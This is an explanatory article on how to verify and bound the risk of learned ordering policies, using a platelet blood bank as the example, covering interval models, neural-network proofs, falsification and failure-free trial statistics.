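Suppose a manager wants the risk of a weekend shortage to be below 1% and knows only that average weekend demand is between 11.5 and 13.8 units. The bank then needs 23 units on Saturday morning, instead of the 20 it would need if the average were known to be 11.5. If demand does average 11.5 and all the units are fresh on Saturday, an average of 1.3 units will expire by Wednesday night instead of 0.4, which wastes the donations of about 17 more people every weekend.

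This much caution may be reasonable, but interval models can be far more cautious than the evidence requires. They normally treat every probability as separate, so the worst case can combine high Monday demand when the bank has six units with low Monday demand when it has seven, although patients' needs don't depend on the bank's stock.

Separate ranges also need a lot of data. The trained platelet policy's chain has 5,209 states, and the bank passes through two of them each day. Even if it never repeated a state, it would need seven years to visit them all. For a state with no observations, the probability of each possible next state gets a range of 0% to 100%.

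Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, reduce this waste by using what is already known about how the probabilities are connected. One of their test problems is a simulated Mars rover that has to collect samples and return home. The chance that a command reaches the rover depends on its position, in a known way, and on the unknown reliability of its communication channels. From the same 100,000 simulated runs, and with 99.9% confidence in both cases, they calculated these limits on the rover's chance of success:

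| Method | Lowest | Highest | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each distinct probability | 0% | 79.7% | 92 seconds |
| Ranges that must fit the same channel reliabilities | 48.8% | 51.5% | 115 seconds |

Only the second result is precise enough to use in deciding whether to launch the rover, and it took just 23 seconds longer.

Platelet demand has an even simpler structure. All the demand probabilities in Gross's model come from seven averages, one for each day of the week, so a bank could estimate those instead of tens of thousands of numbers. With a year of records, it could estimate average weekend demand as 11.5 units, plus or minus about 0.9, with 95% confidence. The risk of a shortage with 20 units would then be between 0.3% and 1.6%.

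The narrower limits hold only if the assumed structure is right. If demand varies more than a Poisson distribution allows, the true risk could be outside them. Sometimes no single set of values fits all the observed ranges. Schnitzer and colleagues treat this as evidence against the structure and return to separate ranges.

### Proofs about the network alone

Some useful properties involve only the policy's network, so checking them requires no model of demand. An example is "on a Friday with fewer than five units in stock, the policy never orders zero". The network gives each possible order a score, and the bank places the order with the highest one. A counterexample would be a Friday stock of fewer than five units for which zero scores highest.

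One way to prove that there is none is to put bounds on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network has a single input, the stock *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 4. Its output is the lead that the best other order has over ordering nothing:

$$\text{lead}=1+\max(0,\,x)-\max(0,\,x-2)$$

If the lead is always positive, the network never orders zero. The function max(0, ·) is a *ReLU*, the most common building block of neural networks. The first ReLU is between 0 and 4 and the second is between 0 and 2, so the lead is between −1 and 5. These bounds don't show whether the lead is always positive, because −1 combines the first ReLU's value at *x* = 0 with the second's value at *x* = 4, and *x* can't have both values at once.

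The solver can now split the range. For stocks from 0 to 2, the second ReLU is 0, so the lead is at least 1. For stocks from 2 to 4, the first ReLU is at least 2 and the second is at most 2, so the lead is again at least 1. The property holds in both halves and is therefore proved for the whole range.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*. The solver α,β-CROWN uses a much more refined version. It won the 2026 edition of an annual contest for such tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

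The splitting can take an extremely long time. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed which are on, the network becomes a simple linear formula. But if the platelet policy's 768 hidden neurons are all ReLUs, there are up to 2⁷⁶⁸ on-off patterns, or about 10²³¹.

Good bounds rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, though not always. Marzari and colleagues explain that the problem is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast for every network could also be used to quickly solve a large class of logical puzzles and scheduling problems, and nobody has found such a method.

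NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check. A standard test in the competition uses 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. When researchers first checked these networks, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

The bank can check the platelet property without a solver, because there are only 126 ways to have fewer than five units spread over five ages and it can run the network on all of them. Even the full list of possible Friday stocks, up to 30 units, has only 324,632 entries. Solvers are useful for policies like Alibaba's, whose 190 inputs have far too many combinations to try.

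Solvers can also compare two runs of the same network. Checking that extra stock never increases an order, a rule Amazon's learned policies sometimes broke, requires this kind of comparison. The competition's older format for stating properties could not express the rule directly, but a version released in 2026 can.

### Why a proof about one decision is not enough

A policy that orders one unit on a Friday with four in stock satisfies the rule against ordering zero. But the store then starts the weekend with at most five units, so the chance of a shortage before Tuesday is at least 97%.

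It would help if a bank proved a stronger rule, for example that stock plus order always comes to at least 26 units on Fridays. By the earlier calculation, the chance of a weekend shortage would then be about 2.8%, or slightly more if some units expire. The network proof covers only what the policy will order, and the 2.8% still depends on the demand model. If demand is higher than the model assumes, the risk rises even though the proof still holds.

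For some systems, a proof about a single step can guarantee how the system behaves however long it runs. Engineers define a number that measures how far the system is from where it should be, then prove that every step reduces it, so the system can never drift away. One task in the 2026 competition involves proofs of this kind for a controller that keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. A small neural network approximates the drone's physics, and the proof applies to that approximation. The method is hard to apply to platelet stocks, because a day of heavy demand can always leave the blood bank worse off.

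The proof can also be wrong. An error in translating a rule led to the false proof about the internet controller Aurora. Solvers usually calculate with exact numbers, but the computer running the policy rounds them, so a decision very close to a tie may come out differently in practice. The tolerances in earlier competitions allowed one tool to prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers began checking the inputs of counterexamples without tolerance.

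They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. On hard problems, though, nobody may know the right answer, so one set of test problems contains counterexamples placed where ordinary searches rarely find them, to catch solvers that report false properties as proven.

### Listing the unsafe inputs

Some methods try to list every input that leads to an unsafe decision, rather than stopping at one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues classify this problem as *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

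Their survey compares an exact method with three faster ones on VCAS, a task in which a network advises aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision:

| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

PREMAP computes bounds, while the two ProVe methods rely on sampling. The error seems to be the share of safe inputs that a method wrongly lists as unsafe. ε-ProVe is nearly 10,000 times faster than the exact method, which took 1 hour and 45 minutes. On three other tasks, the fast methods found between 75% and 90% of the unsafe region.

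A list that is 90% complete is enough for a developer who wants to know what kinds of situations to add to the training data. It would be a poor basis for a shield that blocks only the listed decisions, because the shield would allow the missing 10%.

The percentages also measure the size of the region, not how often the policy enters it. Suppose a bank's policy places unsafe orders for 1,000 different Friday stocks and a method finds 905 of them. The other 95 could include the stock the bank has on most Fridays.

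### What a clean record proves

A bank can also ignore how the policy works and simply count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* trials without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the policy's failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials. For small *n*, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit.

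Here is what this means for a policy that never runs out of stock:

| 100-day periods without a stockout | Time at one bank | Highest plausible risk per period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 months | 63% |
| 30 | 8 years | 9.5% |
| 300 | 82 years | 1% |
| 3,000 | 820 years | 0.1% |

Ten months without a stockout is compatible with a 63% risk of a stockout in any 100 days, though such a record would probably reassure most managers. Showing that this risk is below 0.1% would take 820 years at one bank. A hundred banks could collect the same evidence in about eight years, but only if they had similar demand, never changed the policy and didn't all suffer from the same epidemics and strikes.

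A single stockout in 3,000 periods raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. Reaching the 0.1% target then takes about 4,700 periods in total, if no more stockouts occur.

The evidence therefore has to come from a simulator. Three thousand periods are 300,000 simulated days, about an eighth of the maximum that Gross used for training. But relying on a simulator brings back the problem with exact results. If the simulator's weekend demand is 20% too low, running more trials will make the risk estimate more precise without correcting that error.

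Simulation does have the advantage of working for systems like Alibaba's, which are far too large for model checking.

The formula also assumes that the developers chose the policy before the trials began. Suppose they test 20 policies for 3,000 periods each, and every policy has a true risk of exactly 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one policy has a clean record is 64%. If the developers pick that policy and report only its results, it will look safer than the others although its risk is the same. They should choose a policy first and then test it on new simulated demand.

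### Staying close to a tested policy

Retraining a policy normally makes the old trials irrelevant. Cloete and colleagues' method, SPoRt, keeps some of that evidence usable by limiting how much the new policy can differ from the old one.

It works with policies that choose at random. Suppose a tested policy orders eight units on a certain Monday with probability 50%. If the limit on change, α, is 1.1, the new policy may place that order with a probability of at most 55%. The same limit applies to every possible order in every state. A particular sequence of *T* decisions can then become at most α × α × … × α times as likely, with one α for each decision. Since this is true of every sequence that ends in failure, it is true of the total:

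$$\text{new risk}\le\text{tested risk}\times\alpha^{T}$$

The formula requires no model of the environment, provided the environment stays the same. Its weakness is the exponent. A blood bank places about 72 orders in 100 days, so a tested risk of 0.1% gives these limits:

| Largest allowed increase in any order's probability | α | Limit on the new policy's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.2% |
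| 5% | 1.05 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 96% |

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. They ran the original policy about 10,000 times, with up to 21 decisions per run, and concluded with very high confidence that it failed in at most 0.9% of runs. At an α of 1.12, the guaranteed limit on failures rose to about 10%, while the robot reached its goal only 2% sooner. At 1.25, the limit reached 100%, so there was no longer any guarantee.

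The new policies were much safer in practice than the formula could guarantee. The 1,000 test runs at each setting indicated a failure rate of no more than about 2.5%, even where the formula allowed 100%. When the researchers trained the new policy with the limit in force, this held even at an α of 100. SPoRt may therefore be more useful for making cautious changes than for providing guarantees.

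It also could not start from Gross's trained policy, which always places the same order in the same state. Every other order has a probability of zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so the new policy could never try one. A bank would first have to test a policy that varies its orders at random, which managers might reasonably dislike.

### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is a deliberate search for situations in which a policy fails. It can find failures in minutes that ordinary trials might take years to reveal, because it starts where failure seems likely.

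Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine it with model checking. Their method has three stages:

1. Group similar states from recorded runs, and build a small model of how the policy moves between the groups.
2. Check this model with Storm.
3. If Storm finds no violation, run the policy from the states that look most dangerous. When a situation is already common in the records, alter it to make it less familiar.

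They tested the method on two navigation tasks and on simulated insulin dosing for diabetes, running the search 100 times for each. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The search, which they ran regardless of Storm's result, found 94 in one navigation task and 86 in the other. For insulin, an existing search method found the most violations, 100, but these were much closer to situations already in the records.

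After the researchers added a shield to the two navigation policies, Storm found no violations, but the search still found 63 for one policy and 57 for the other. A clean result from a simplified model can therefore be misleading. The small model was often a poor copy of the policy. It matched the policy's action in 83% of the groups in one navigation task, but in only 51% in the other and 37% for insulin.

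Some of the violations may not be real failures. The search counts a violation when a learned estimate of risk passes a threshold, whether or not anything goes wrong in the simulation. Altering a state can also produce one that could never occur, such as a blood bank with freshly delivered platelets on a Sunday.

Le and colleagues also give a theorem that limits the chance of missing a violation. It assumes that:

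- every unsafe run either appears in the small model or starts in a state that the model marks as high-risk;
- the risk estimates are accurate to within a fixed error everywhere;
- the software recognises unfamiliar situations, except with a small probability.

The first assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, and a developer couldn't easily check it. The proof outline also doesn't allow for a search that runs out of time. If 100 runs find nothing, the policy may be safe, or the search may have covered the wrong places.

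For a blood bank, the search would need a limit on demand, because a weekend of the highest demand in Gross's model would cause a shortage under every policy. Searching for ordinary demand that leads the policy to order too little on a Friday would be more useful, because the policy would be the cause of that shortage and retraining could fix it.

### The guarantees compared

The table includes the guarantees from model checking, constrained training and shields as well as the ones above.

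| Method | What it assumes | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model checking | The model's probabilities and rules are correct | The exact risk of one policy over a stated period | Demand changes, or the property counts empty shelves instead of shortages |
| Constrained training | The finished policy meets the constraint | An average, such as shortage days per run, stays within a limit | Shortages cluster in a few runs or around holidays |
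| Shield that allows no risk | The model includes everything the environment might do | The policy never breaks the rule | No order may be safe enough, as with platelets |
| Shield with a limit for each decision | The model's probabilities are correct | After each allowed action, a low-risk way to continue exists | Small risks add up over a year |
| Shield with a total risk budget | The model's probabilities are correct and the limit is achievable | The chance of a first failure stays within the budget | The shield stops restricting orders after the first shortage |
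| Shield with a learned model | A backup policy and a safe region exist, and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are sound | The total risk stays within a limit | The model is inaccurate early on, or the backup makes every decision |
| Interval model | The true probabilities lie within the ranges | The worst-case risk | Wide ranges give a useless limit or lead to wasted stock |
| Proof about the network | The solver is correct and the rule is translated correctly | Every decision in a stated set of situations follows the rule | Orders that follow the rule still lead to shortages |
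| List of unsafe inputs | Enough computing time, or representative samples for the faster methods | Where the policy breaks a rule, completely or in part | The missing part includes common situations |
| Trials without a failure | Trials are independent, match real conditions and start after the policy is chosen | An upper limit on the failure rate, with stated confidence | The simulator understates demand |
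| SPoRt | The environment stays the same and the new policy stays close to a tested one | An upper limit on the new policy's risk | The limit reaches 100% after small changes |
| Guided falsification | The simulator is realistic | A failure is possible, if the search finds a real one | The search misses failures, so finding none does not prove safety |
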